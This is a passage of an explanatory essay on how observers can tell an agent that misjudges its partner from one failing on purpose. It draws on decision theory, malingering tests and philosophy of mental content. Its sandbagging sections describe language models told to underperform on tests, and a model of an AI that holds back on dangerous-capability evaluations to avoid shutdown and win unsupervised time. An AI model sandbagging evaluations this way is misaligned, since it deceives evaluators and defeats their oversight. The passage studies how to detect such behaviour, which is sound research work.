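Richens and Everitt's theorem extends this kind of calculation to every relevant variable. It applies to almost all environments of the kind they study, where the agent's decision does not change the facts that determine its success. The observer can recover the agent's causal model exactly if the agent always makes the best choice. If the agent falls slightly short, the errors in the recovered model are small and grow in proportion to the shortfall.

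This doesn't conflict with the medical example, where the observer had seen the system only with ordinary patients and had to predict what it would do after an intervention. Here, the observer already knows what the agent does under every intervention in a very large set, more than most people could test on a teammate, and only has to work out why.

Whether the theorem covers an agent also depends on the aim the observer assumes it has. M wants to match but succeeds in only 10% of rounds when it could succeed in 90%, far below the performance the theorem requires. The observer worked out M's belief only by assuming that M acts sensibly on whatever it believes. D performs as well as possible if its aim is to mismatch, and very badly if its aim is to match. An observer who wrongly took D for a loyal player would think it incompetent, even though D has an accurate model of its partner.

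Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, some with several steps. The observer has it choose between two goals that it can't both achieve. Its choice shows which goal it thinks is more achievable, and many such choices together show how likely it thinks each action is to have each effect. The more steps the agent can handle, the more accurate its model of the environment must be, even if it often fails. If an agent can handle only goals reached immediately after its first action, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

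Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers an agent's model from its behaviour and aim, with inverse planning, which they describe as inferring the aim from the behaviour and model. Both methods require the observer to know two of the three, but someone watching a player who keeps losing knows only the behaviour.

Their method also works only if the agent adopts the goals it is given. D might accept an instruction to match but keep mismatching. The observer would then calculate from the wrong aim, and could attribute a false belief to D even though D knew exactly what its partner would do.

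The machine tests can sometimes expose this mistake. D switches to left when the chance of facing a machine that always plays right passes 4/9. An agent that wanted to match would have no reason to do this, whatever it believed about its partner, because right has only become more likely. The observer would then have to stop assuming either that D wants to match or that it acts sensibly on its beliefs.

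## Does doing worse than chance prove intent?

Sometimes an observer can't change the game and has only a score to go on. Psychologists who examine people suspected of faking a disability look for intent in the score itself, using a method called symptom validity testing. The person answers a series of questions, each with two possible answers. Someone who can't tell which answer is right has to guess, and will get about half of them right. Someone who gets far fewer than half right seems to be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

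*A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* traces the method to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and to work by Pankratz, Fausti and Peed in the mid-1970s. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a simple version. A man suspected of theft appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and the man chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of getting ten wrong in a row, so Tsuji concluded that the man was pretending.

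Binder and Chafetz (2017) call a score below chance a "smoking gun" in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*. By that standard, M appears to be failing on purpose because it matches its partner in only 10% of rounds, but it is trying to match in every round.

### How often feigners score that low

Loring, Larrabee and colleagues (2006), in *Victoria Symptom Validity Test Performance in a Heterogenous Clinical Sample*, reviewed results from a memory test in which patients see a five-digit number, wait up to 15 seconds, and then try to pick it out from a pair. In the 24 hard questions, the wrong number is the right one with two digits swapped. They counted scores of seven or fewer on these questions as below chance, since someone guessing would score that low about 3% of the time.

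Only one of 346 patients referred by doctors got seven or fewer right, compared with five of 25 referred by lawyers, insurers or workers' compensation schemes. The patient referred by a doctor may have been unlucky. Thirty-eight of the 346 scored 15 or lower, and if all 38 were guessing, we would expect about one to get seven or fewer. Luck is a poor explanation for the other five, because four of them got five or fewer right, which a guesser does about once in 300 tests.

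Binder and Chafetz argue for a looser standard when testing social security claimants, counting a score as below chance if a guesser would do that badly up to 20% of the time. On the 24 hard questions, this would raise the cut-off from seven to nine. It would not have caught any more of the 25 patients, but it would have flagged eight or nine of the doctors' patients instead of one, as well as a patient with an intellectual disability whom Loring and colleagues had left out of both groups. The looser standard may suit social security claimants better because they have more reason to feign than most of these patients, but it makes the evidence weaker in each case.

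Most people who feign don't score below chance. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, examined 470 patients' results on two tests of this kind and found nobody below chance. A rule that required a below-chance score would have missed most of the patients whose results were not credible.

Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that, in laboratory studies, forced choice tests catch 40–60% of people told to feign and clear about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of the feigners deliberately choose wrong answers. Another 45–50% realise that this would look suspicious, so they mix right and wrong answers to get about half right.

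Orthey and colleagues tried to catch people who do this. They told 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness and asked them 100 times to pick the green square from a red and green pair. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 20 answers, that is about 11 switches rather than nine or ten, which could easily be luck. In 100 answers, it is about 59 rather than 50, a gap of roughly two standard deviations. If you compared a randomly chosen feigner with a randomly chosen simulated guesser, the number of switches would correctly identify the feigner 69% of the time.

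For half of the students, the squares also varied in faintness. This makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but some feigners seemed to think it should. Answers varied with faintness enough to flag 28% of feigners, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. However, the number of switches no longer identified feigners reliably in this version.

Clinicians can also set the cut-off well above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person sees 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair. Guessing would give about 25 right answers, but a score of 45 or lower raises suspicion because the test is much easier than it looks. All 40 patients with dementia in Erdodi's samples scored above chance on such tests. This method compares the person with people who have real impairments,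 so a score can be suspicious even if the person didn't avoid any right answers. Using it on a teammate would require knowing how badly honest players do when they misjudge their partners.

Another remedy is to give several tests. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, studied 1,032 people undergoing forensic examinations and found that several tests were more likely to produce a below-chance score than one. On two of the three tests, such scores were also more common in the sections that seemed harder, perhaps because feigners think a disabled person would fail there. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* reports that single tests identified between 0% and 65% of 151 people told to feign attention deficit disorder. Few people with the disorder had five or more very poor results,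 but 58% of the feigners did.

More tests also mean more chances to accuse an honest person. Suppose five tests each wrongly flag 10% of honest people. If the errors were independent, 0.9% of honest people would fail three or more tests. But Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann (2014), in *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests*, report that people who fail one test are more likely to fail others. In a simulation with a typical correlation between tests, 3.6% of honest people failed three or more. Bilder and colleagues advise clinicians to rely on data about the particular combination of tests they use, because no general formula fits the published results well.

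### What a low score rules out

Suppose an agent in the matching game succeeds in two of 20 rounds. The probability that a guesser would do this badly or worse is

(1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ = 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002.

M and D each succeed in 10% of rounds, so each would get two or fewer matches about 68% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as a guesser would. The result therefore shows that the agent isn't guessing, but it doesn't favor D over M.

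In the matching game, such a low score doesn't even show that the agent has any information about its partner. The agent with the stuck left button scores just as low, because its partner favours left. Symptom validity tests avoid this problem by putting the correct answer on each side about equally often, so a person who always chooses the right-hand side scores about half.

We can change the matching game in the same way. The partner plays left and right equally often, and before each round a lamp lights up on one side. The partner chooses the lit side in 90% of rounds. M wrongly believes that this happens in only 10% of rounds, so it chooses the unlit side to try to match. D knows the true rate and chooses the unlit side to mismatch.

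| Agent | Success when the partner favours left | Success with balanced moves and a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always plays right | 10% | 50% |
| M | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 10% |

When the partner's moves are balanced, the agent with the stuck button should score about chance, but M can still score below it. A very low score on a balanced test shows that the agent is responding to information about the right answer but using it the wrong way round, either because its beliefs are reversed or because its aim is.

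Clinicians can usually dismiss a reversed belief because it would be strange. The theft suspect would have needed to think that the less valuable coins were worth more, or that Tsuji was asking for the smaller sum. The Test of Memory Malingering also gives people feedback on their answers, which should correct such a mistake. Beliefs about a partner are much easier to get backwards, as happened with the odd key in the Minecraft rescue missions.

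The same score can therefore mean different things in a clinic and on a team. Loring and colleagues cite estimates that 30–40% of people with a clear financial incentive feign. Suppose 300 of 1,000 such people feign and 40% of them avoid the right answers, while five honest people misunderstand the test and answer backwards. Then 120 of the 125 people who score far below chance, or 96%, are feigning. Suppose instead that ten of 1,000 teammates are saboteurs and 40 honest ones have a reversed model of their partner. If all 50 score that low, only ten of them, or 20%, are failing on purpose.

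Clinicians who have ruled out a misunderstanding may still not know what the person wants. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* explains that an examiner who has shown that someone is feigning still has to assess the motive. Some people feign to get money, while others have no obvious outside reward and may want to be treated as ill.

### Language models told to do badly

An AI system might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) examined whether looking for below-chance scores would catch language models that were told to do this. The study used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four types of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. Every question had ten options, so guessing would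 give a score of about 10%.

Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered a prediction about what would happen when the models were told to underperform. In at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject, the score would be significantly below 10%. This happened in none of them. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law. The economics results show how differently the models behaved:

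| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, but they could avoid right answers when told to pick the answer least likely to be correct. With only about 167 questions per subject, just four of their eight scores under this second instruction are low enough to pass the study's strict test of significance, although Cacioli writes that the scores would pass it. Qwen's score in law was 12%, which is above chance. Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but it didn't fall below chance in any subject, even when told to pick the least likely answer.

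The wording of the instruction may explain part of this, because the models were told to act like a much weaker model as well as to underperform deliberately. A very weak model would guess, so a model that imitated one perfectly would score about 10%, like the human feigners who aim for a believable mixture of right and wrong answers. Scores below 10% would have been evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers, but their absence doesn't show that it was doing its best.

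Llama seemed to simply favor certain answer positions, rather than imitate a weak model or avoid right answers. When told to underperform, it chose the fifth or sixth option, E or F, for 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 33 percentage points higher than it did under ordinary instructions.

Since the options had always appeared in the same order, Llama might have chosen E and F because of something about the wrong answers that usually appeared there. Cacioli tested this in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which used the same models and questions. For each question, a program shifted all the options by the same number of places, moving those at the end to the start. Llama should keep giving the same letter if it was choosing by position, whereas its letter should move with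 the option if it was choosing by content.

Cacioli's registered test required Llama to give the same letter on more than half of the questions. It did so on 37.3%, followed the content on 19.7%, and did neither on the rest, so the result was inconclusive. But the overall pattern of letters hardly changed. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the new one. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3% when it was at A. This is good evidence of a general pull toward certain positions, though it doesn't explain individual answers.

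The 4.3% is well below chance, but it doesn't show that Llama recognised the right answer and avoided it. Llama rarely chose A, so it usually got the question wrong when A was correct, much as an agent with a stuck left button misses a partner who favours left. An observer who saw only those questions could easily mistake this habit for intent.

Cacioli suggests checking whether a model's answers are unusually concentrated on a few positions. This check would have flagged Llama, but nobody has measured how often other difficult or hostile instructions produce the same pattern in a model that isn't underperforming. Llama's tendency to choose E also varied, as it chose E only 31.8% of the time in the earlier study.

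These results apply to models with up to about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that were explicitly told to underperform. In the follow-up, only Llama complied enough to be tested. Cacioli points out that larger models may choose wrong answers by their content. If they do, checking for below-chance scores could work better, and checking for favoured answer positions could fail.

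### Using the order of the scores

A total score leaves out the order of successes and failures. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to distinguish sandbagging from inability. A bandit problem is a series of choices between options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines. In a survival bandit problem, the agent also has to keep a running total from crossing a limit.

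In their model, an AI system takes 50 tests of dangerous abilities. On each, it chooses one of five actions, which lead to scores between 0 and 90. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4. The system wants high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the limit, it gets a further period without supervision, during which it can take the most dangerous action every time. Its prospects are therefore

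expected gain during the tests + (chance of surviving) × (unsupervised rounds) × 78.4.

With 100 unsupervised rounds, survival is worth 7,840 points. If the limit is 1,000, the best plan is to take the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tests and then hold back. Dyer and colleagues compare this plan with that of an incapable system, which they assume always takes the safest action.

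For each plan, the observer calculates the likelihood of the whole sequence of scores by multiplying the probabilities of the individual scores, given what the plan would do at each point. The observer then divides the likelihood for the incapable system by the likelihood for the sandbagger, and treats the system as a sandbagger unless this ratio is high enough.

Most of the evidence comes from tests on which the two plans differ. The most dangerous action scores 90 with a probability of 0.75, and the safest with a probability of 0.01. A 90 on the first test is therefore 75 times as likely from a sandbagger that starts with the most dangerous action as from the incapable system. A zero is 95 times as likely from the incapable system. Once the sandbagger also switches to the safest action, further scores don't help separate them.

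Dyer and colleagues tried the test on 10,000 simulated sequences from each kind of system. With a limit of 500, it separated sandbaggers from incapable systems almost perfectly, even when systems that survived would get an enormous number of unsupervised rounds. With a limit of 100 and 100 unsupervised rounds, it was almost useless, because a sandbagger has so little room for dangerous answers, and so much to lose, that it behaves almost exactly like an incapable system. A limit of 100 would also catch many harmless systems, since one that always took the safest action would average 120 points if allowed to finish. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the system from learning how strict the limit is, or how long it might later act unsupervised.

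The test depends on the observer knowing a great deal:

- what the system wants, and how likely each action is to produce each score
- the limit and the length of the unsupervised period that the system expects
- that a sandbagger would follow the best possible plan
- what an incapable system would do.

Dyer and colleagues recognise that an advanced system might expect the test and depart from the best plan to avoid detection. They also tested the method only in simulations, where every sequence came from one of the two plans. A real system might do well on easy early tasks and badly on harder later ones without failing on purpose. The test would have to classify it as either incapable or sandbagging, and its high early scores would count heavily as evidence of the latter.

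## What can an agent's internal parts show?

Scores can't show whether an agent's beliefs or its aim is reversed, but an observer who could look inside the agent might find out. M would contain a false belief about its partner and D a true one. As Armstrong writes in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, two programs with identical outputs can still use different models. His theorem that any aim fits any behaviour applies to observers who see only what an agent does, not to those who can also read its program. But someone reading the program still has to work out what each part represents, which raises many of the same problems.

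### Inside Alice's poker program

Armstrong wrote a short program for the poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob bets confidently. It makes two estimates. The first, h₁, uses Alice's cards and the shared cards to work out how likely she is to beat a random hand. The second, h₂, uses only Bob's behaviour. A weight *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how much each estimate counts:

P_win = *a*h₁ + (1 − *a*)h₂.

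If P_win is greater than 0.5, Alice calls. Otherwise she folds.

Only one of Bob's 990 possible pairs beats her, so h₁ is about 0.999. Suppose Bob's confidence brings h₂ down to 0.2. Alice then calls if *a* is 1 and folds if *a* is 0, and the switch comes when *a* is about 0.38. (Armstrong at one point describes h₂ as rising with Bob's confidence, but the program acts as he says only if h₂ falls.)

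The weight *a* seems to be part of what Alice believes, since it reflects how far she trusts the cards over Bob's manner. The "greater than" sign seems to represent her aim. If we replace it with "less than", she calls when P_win is low, as if she wanted to lose. A version with "greater than" and *a* = 1 calls because the cards favour Alice and she wants to win. A version with "less than" and *a* = 0 also calls, because Bob's manner suggests that she will lose, which is what she wants. Someone reading the program can tell the two versions apart by the weight and the sign.

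This works only if the names in the program are accurate. We can be fairly sure what h₁ represents, because it rises with the strength of Alice's hand. All we know about h₂ is that it falls as Bob looks more confident. Alice may think that Bob bluffs, looking confident when his cards are poor. A low h₂ would then go with a weak hand for Bob, and "chance that Bob wins" would be a better name for it. With "greater than" and *a* = 0, Alice would still fold, but she would be folding a hand that she expected to win. The same program could therefore belong to an Alice who wants the money or to one who wants to lose.

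Armstrong suggests that it would be easier to tell what h₂ is about if it learned in the right direction when Bob showed his cards, and if it took in Alice's cards as well as Bob's behaviour. If better cards for Alice raise h₂ while Bob's manner stays the same, h₂ is probably tracking her chances rather than his. Someone could still claim that h₂ has the ranking of poker hands backwards, but they would have to explain why h₁ has it right. Armstrong thinks that when a program's parts are connected richly enough to each other and to the world, only a few interpretations of them make sense.

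### One program with two names

The matching game shows how much depends on these names. M's program could store the number 0.1 and play left if the stored number is above 0.5. D's could store 0.9 and play left if the stored number is below 0.5. These are different programs, but what they believe and want depends on what the number stands for:

| Program | Number is the partner's share of left moves | Number is the partner's share of right moves |
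|---|---|---|
| Stores 0.1, plays left if above 0.5 | Wants to match, wrong belief (M) | Wants to mismatch, correct belief (D) |
| Stores 0.9, plays left if below 0.5 | Wants to mismatch, correct belief (D) | Wants to match, wrong belief (M) |

Alice's Codenames program has the same ambiguity. Her map of Bob's associations is a table called Bob_wordmap, and she picks the word with the smallest number. Armstrong points out that one could rename the table Negative_Bob_wordmap, so that small numbers mark the words Bob is least likely to mean. Her guesses would stay the same. Under the original name, Alice is looking for Bob's card and picks "New York" by mistake, but under the new name she picks it because she knows that Bob doesn't mean it.

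In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. An observer with black-box knowledge knows what the agent would do in any situation. One with white-box knowledge also knows the agent's program. One with structured white-box knowledge can also label the program's parts as "beliefs", "preferences" and so on. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between the many programs that can produce the same behaviour, but fails as a guide for choosing between the many sets of labels that can fit one program.

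Armstrong's diagram of an agent shows why. Information flows into a belief part and a preference part, and both feed a part that selects actions. The diagram still fits if we swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". We could also treat the first two parts as wires and call everything else the action selector. This second description is almost the same as the planner that ignores its aim, and Armstrong again takes it to be simpler than a sensible description.

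One commenter asked what would happen if no part of the program corresponded to preferences, and only the people watching it inferred them. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a program, just as people use them to interpret each other. He suggested that some labels might still be more natural or useful than others.

Armstrong proposes narrowing the choice by adding more of the assumptions people already make about beliefs and preferences. For example, new information should usually change preferences more slowly than beliefs. By this standard, Alice's table is a belief, because it changes after every round. But M never revises its belief about its partner, so an observer who relied on speed alone might mistake it for a preference.

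Another commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends after the first period. The change is easy to describe if we separate what each team is trying to do from how it plays, because only the goal it attacks has to change. Armstrong replied that it was worth finding out by experiment whether preferences are so easy to separate from the rest of an agent. The same idea suggests a test for M. Reversing either its belief about its present partner or its aim will make it start matching this partner. If we reverse only the belief, it will play as before with everyone else. If we reverse only the aim, it will start failing with every partner it understands correctly.

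Armstrong's answer to the renaming problem in Codenames also depends on what a part does elsewhere. He supposes that Bob_wordmap belongs to a larger routine, Bob_model, which becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob or thinks about what he does, and that Bob_wordmap clearly works as a word map in other contexts. He says we might then be able to conclude that Alice is trying and failing to model Bob's thinking, rather than losing on purpose.

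The larger routine is good evidence that the table is about Bob, but it doesn't show that Alice wants to win with him, because a saboteur trying to avoid Bob's card would also need a model of him. How Alice uses such tables elsewhere is more helpful. Suppose she has a similar table for Carol, in which small numbers mark the words that Carol connects with a clue, and she plays well with Carol. Small numbers in Bob's table then probably mean the same thing. This resembles Lewis's argument about the defective calculator, except that it compares uses of a part within one agent. The comparison would not rule out a table that Alice built specifically to lose with Bob, so the observer would also want to see her use Bob's table when she had no reason to fail.

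### How can a part be wrong?

Calling the table a mistaken map of Bob's associations means that it is about those associations but gets them wrong. Philosophers call this misrepresentation and have found it hard to explain. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the person's mental state must be about cats or crumpled paper, since both can cause it, so the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because adding another "or" to what a state is about can turn any apparent error into a truth.

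On the simplest theory, a belief is about whatever causes it. M's belief is caused by a partner who plays left 90% of the time, so it would be about a partner of that kind. M would then be right about its partner and would have to be failing on purpose, like D.

Armstrong's own account of symbols has a related difficulty. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he says that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for something outside it, within a given set of environments, if knowing the first lets us predict the second well. Suppose a program is trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures where all the cats are black and all the dogs are white. Within the training set, its output is as much a symbol for "black" as for "cat". We could separate the two meanings only by showing it something like a white cat. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) argues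 that connecting symbols to the world is a practical problem that programs need to solve at least partly through experience.

But a test based on prediction ignores direction. We can read the temperature from a thermometer whose scale runs backwards, as long as we know that it does. Similarly, if Alice's table were exactly reversed, we could still use it to predict Bob's associations. It would count as a symbol for them, but the test wouldn't show whether Alice was reading it the right way round. If the table were a jumble, it would predict nothing about Bob, so it would not count as a symbol for his associations, not even a false one.

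The choice of environments helps identify some errors. A thermostat tracks the temperature well in a laboratory, but if someone leaves its thermometer in the sun, the reading no longer matches the air temperature. We can call this an error because the reading was accurate elsewhere. Armstrong also points out that a person could move the thermometer into the shade, while no information would lead the thermostat to correct itself. Choosing environments doesn't fully solve the disjunction problem, because we can nearly always invent an outside fact that fits the agent's state perfectly. A guard watching a greenhouse might be tracking "an intruder, or a mannequin, or a gas that causes delusions". Armstrong's answer is to prefer facts that make sense without reference to the guard.

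The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain error through functions. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and the right background circumstances, the condition is certain. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels started ringing them too, it would no longer do so. For Dretske, a state is about what it has the function of indicating, and it can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function. If learning gave one of M's states the function of indicating partners who favour right, M would be wrong when a partner who favours left produced that state.

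But it can be hard to say what a state's function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. They have misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north.

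Functions that come from learning raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates Fodor's objection with a student who has learned to recognise dogs and then mistakes a fox for one. The fox would have had the same effect during training, so perhaps the student learned to recognise "dogs or foxes". If we answer that the teacher meant only dogs, we are using the teacher's aims to explain what the student's thoughts are about.

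Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, works out what an agent's internal state means from how the agent uses it. For example, a frog has a state that makes it snap at small, dark, moving things. Snapping helped its ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she says the state means that there is food there. The state doesn't have to be right every time, as long as it was right often enough for frogs to benefit.

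On this view, small numbers in Alice's table mark the words that her partner has in mind if she kept her way of guessing because it won games, but the words that he doesn't have in mind if she kept it because it lost them. To tell which, we would have to know what counted as success for Alice in the past, and that is close to knowing her aim.

The philosopher David Papineau makes this dependence more explicit. In his theory, a desire is about the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is about the condition that must hold for acting on it to satisfy the desire. In the matching game, playing right produces a match only if the partner plays right, and a mismatch only if the partner plays left. If an agent that plays right wants to match, the belief behind its choice is that the partner will play right, which is usually false. If it wants to mismatch, the same state is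 the belief that the partner will play left, which is usually true. The observer therefore has to learn the aim from the agent's history before identifying the belief.

A new desire has no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots as horns. Papineau can say that this desire gets its meaning from familiar concepts, but he then has to explain why only some desires do. D's wish to lose to a particular partner could also be new.

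Robert Cummins separates a representation's target, what it is aimed at on a given occasion, from its content. In the example of the blowing paper, the target is the paper and the content is a cat. M's target is its present partner, and the content is a partner who favours right. If the target of Alice's table is what Bob means, the content doesn't fit it, but if the target is what he doesn't mean, the content does. Armstrong's larger Bob_model is mainly evidence about the target, and the table's use in other contexts is evidence about the content. The observer needs separate evidence for each, because an observer who always chose the target that best fitted the content would never find a mistake.

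Alice's table is a difficult case because it is wrong about Bob every time. Mendelovici argues that a representation can misrepresent in the same way every time. For example, someone might think that weight is intrinsic to objects. That belief is false of every object, but it would explain why the person expected a rock to be as hard to lift on the moon. Many causal theories have trouble with such cases because they need at least some correct uses to determine what a representation means.

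Mendelovici's example suggests looking at what else Alice expects. If she really thinks Bob connects "Aquatic" with "New York", she should be willing to bet that he would say "aquatic" if someone asked him to describe the city. A saboteur who knew he didn't make that connection would bet against it, unless she was also trying to hide what she knew.

Philosophers disagree about how to tell which of a state's causes give it its content. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no account based on information or biological function picks out content as precisely as people usually assume. But many of the disputed differences are smaller than the one between M and D. We may not need to decide whether a frog represents food or a small dark thing to tell whether a belief is about left or right. We can often tell from how the agent uses the same part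 with other partners, but only if we have some evidence about its aim with them.

### Whose aim is it?

In discussing some of these problems with commenters on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggested that people often form models of real or imagined situations and label some actions or outcomes in them as better than others. He called a model with such a label a proto-preference. One commenter objected that Armstrong's own impossibility theorem applied unchanged to proto-preferences. Armstrong answered that the theorem covers only behaviour, while his method also uses information about what happens inside the person. But he acknowledged that the method still needs the normative assumption that these labels, once combined, correspond to what the person actually wants.

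The commenter also asked how an observer could know which models and labels belonged to the person. Someone who models another person has something like a small copy of them in their head, and the copy has its own models and labels. To understand Bob's clue, Alice has to represent that Bob wants her to pick "Dolphin". If we find a label in her that marks picking "Dolphin" as good, the label might reflect her own aim or the aim she attributes to Bob. D can also represent that its partner wants to match, so finding an aim of matching inside D doesn't show that D has that aim.

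Armstrong replied to several of these objections by pointing to his work on what symbols mean, since an AI system would have to establish what the labels mean before it could use them. He also said that he counted people's attitudes to their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves. He did not explain how to separate Alice's own labels from those in her model of Bob. One way would be to change a label. If it belonged to her model of Bob, her predictions about him should change, and if it was her own, her choices should change even when her predictions stayed the same.

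Nobody can yet do this with a person's brain. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't identify people's models this way and wouldn't be able to within ten years. Armstrong admitted he might have been a bit glib about neuroscience, which he placed at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the possibilities. He hoped his definition would still help an AI system judge when to trust other evidence, such as what people say about themselves. The commenter had many doubts but was more optimistic about this approach to learning people's values than about any other.

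Armstrong kept the idea in a later research agenda, which links each partial preference to the model the person was using at the time. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* qualifies this claim with the word "supposedly". Identifying the model is still a large part of the problem.

### Programs with a known training objective

Engineers can at least know what they rewarded an AI program for during training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues tested such programs using a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points together by delivering soup. Agents that learned by playing with copies of themselves worked very well with those copies but much less well with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of real players,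 generally did better with people.

The training never rewarded an agent for letting its partner down, so deliberate failure is unlikely. The agents had probably come to rely on a partner who played as they did. They had no separate part that engineers had labelled as a model of the partner, and their mistaken model was implicit in their habits. As with the dog and the fox, it is unclear whether the agents were wrong at all. They were wrong about people if training gave their habits the function of fitting partners in general, but if the function was to fit copies of themselves, they were right about the copies and people fell outside the habits' range.

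Later work supports the first explanation for practical purposes. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an Overcooked agent with varied partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. It did better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human play. The researchers improved cooperation by changing the training partners while still rewarding soup delivery, as we would expect if the original agents were mistaken about their partners and were not trying to fail.

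But we can know an agent's reward without knowing exactly what it is aiming at. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to see it. This keeps them away from predators in the valley below, so natural selection favours the habit. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill means that there are no predators there. Pietroski thinks it is about red. If someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Similarly, an Overcooked agent could be aiming at something that usually accompanied delivering soup during training. If it failed with people because it was pursuing that instead, it would be neither M nor D.

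A program's parts are easier to see in the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at settings that made it stronger than any human. These attackers were weak Go players that human amateurs could beat. In their best-known attack, they led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

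KataGo contains a part that its developers trained on finished games to estimate its chance of winning, and its search favours moves with higher estimates. It is therefore like Alice's poker program after the names and the "greater than" sign have been checked. In the lost games, KataGo typically kept rating its position as winning until shortly before the capture. A program that judged the position correctly and was trying to lose should have given itself a low chance of winning and chosen moves that lowered it further, so the high estimates are strong evidence of a mistake. The mistake seems to have been mostly about whether the stones were safe, though KataGo's search also assumed that its opponent judged positions as it did.

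KataGo's developers later trained it on positions from these attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other kinds of defence. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers could beat every defence. A program can therefore keep losing to weak opponents after its developers try to correct it, even though nobody has rewarded it for losing.

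### Other people's beliefs in language models

No part of a language model is labelled as a model of others, so researchers have to look for one. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave models stories in which a character might not know about an important event. Simple classifiers could predict both what was true in the story and what the character believed from the models' internal activity. When the researchers altered the activity that carried this information, the models' answers to questions about beliefs changed considerably. This is evidence that the models used the information, which the classifiers' success alone wouldn't show.

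Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced more of the process in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using short stories in which two characters each changed the state of an object and might not see what the other did. The model marked each character, object and state by order of appearance. When asked what a character believed, it used these marks to find the right state, then retrieved the word for it. If the story said that one character could see the other, the model also formed a mark linking the two and used it to add the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs. The researchers tested these steps by copying the model's internal activity from one story to another and checking whether the answer changed as they had predicted.

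These results partly address the worry about small copies of other people. In simple stories, researchers could separate what one character believed from what another believed and from what was true. They did not have to separate the characters' aims from the model's own, because the model only answered questions about the stories. A saboteur could use the same process to work out what its partner believes and then choose the action most likely to mislead that partner. To tell M from D in a language model, researchers would have to study the model while it plays with a partner and find out how its prediction of the partner's move affects its own move.

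## What does learning from failure reveal?

So far, M has kept its false belief however often it lost, but most agents learn. A player who misjudges its partner gets evidence of the mistake in nearly every lost round, while a player who loses on purpose sees only what it expected. If both learn, only the player who misjudged its partner should improve.

### The list and the record

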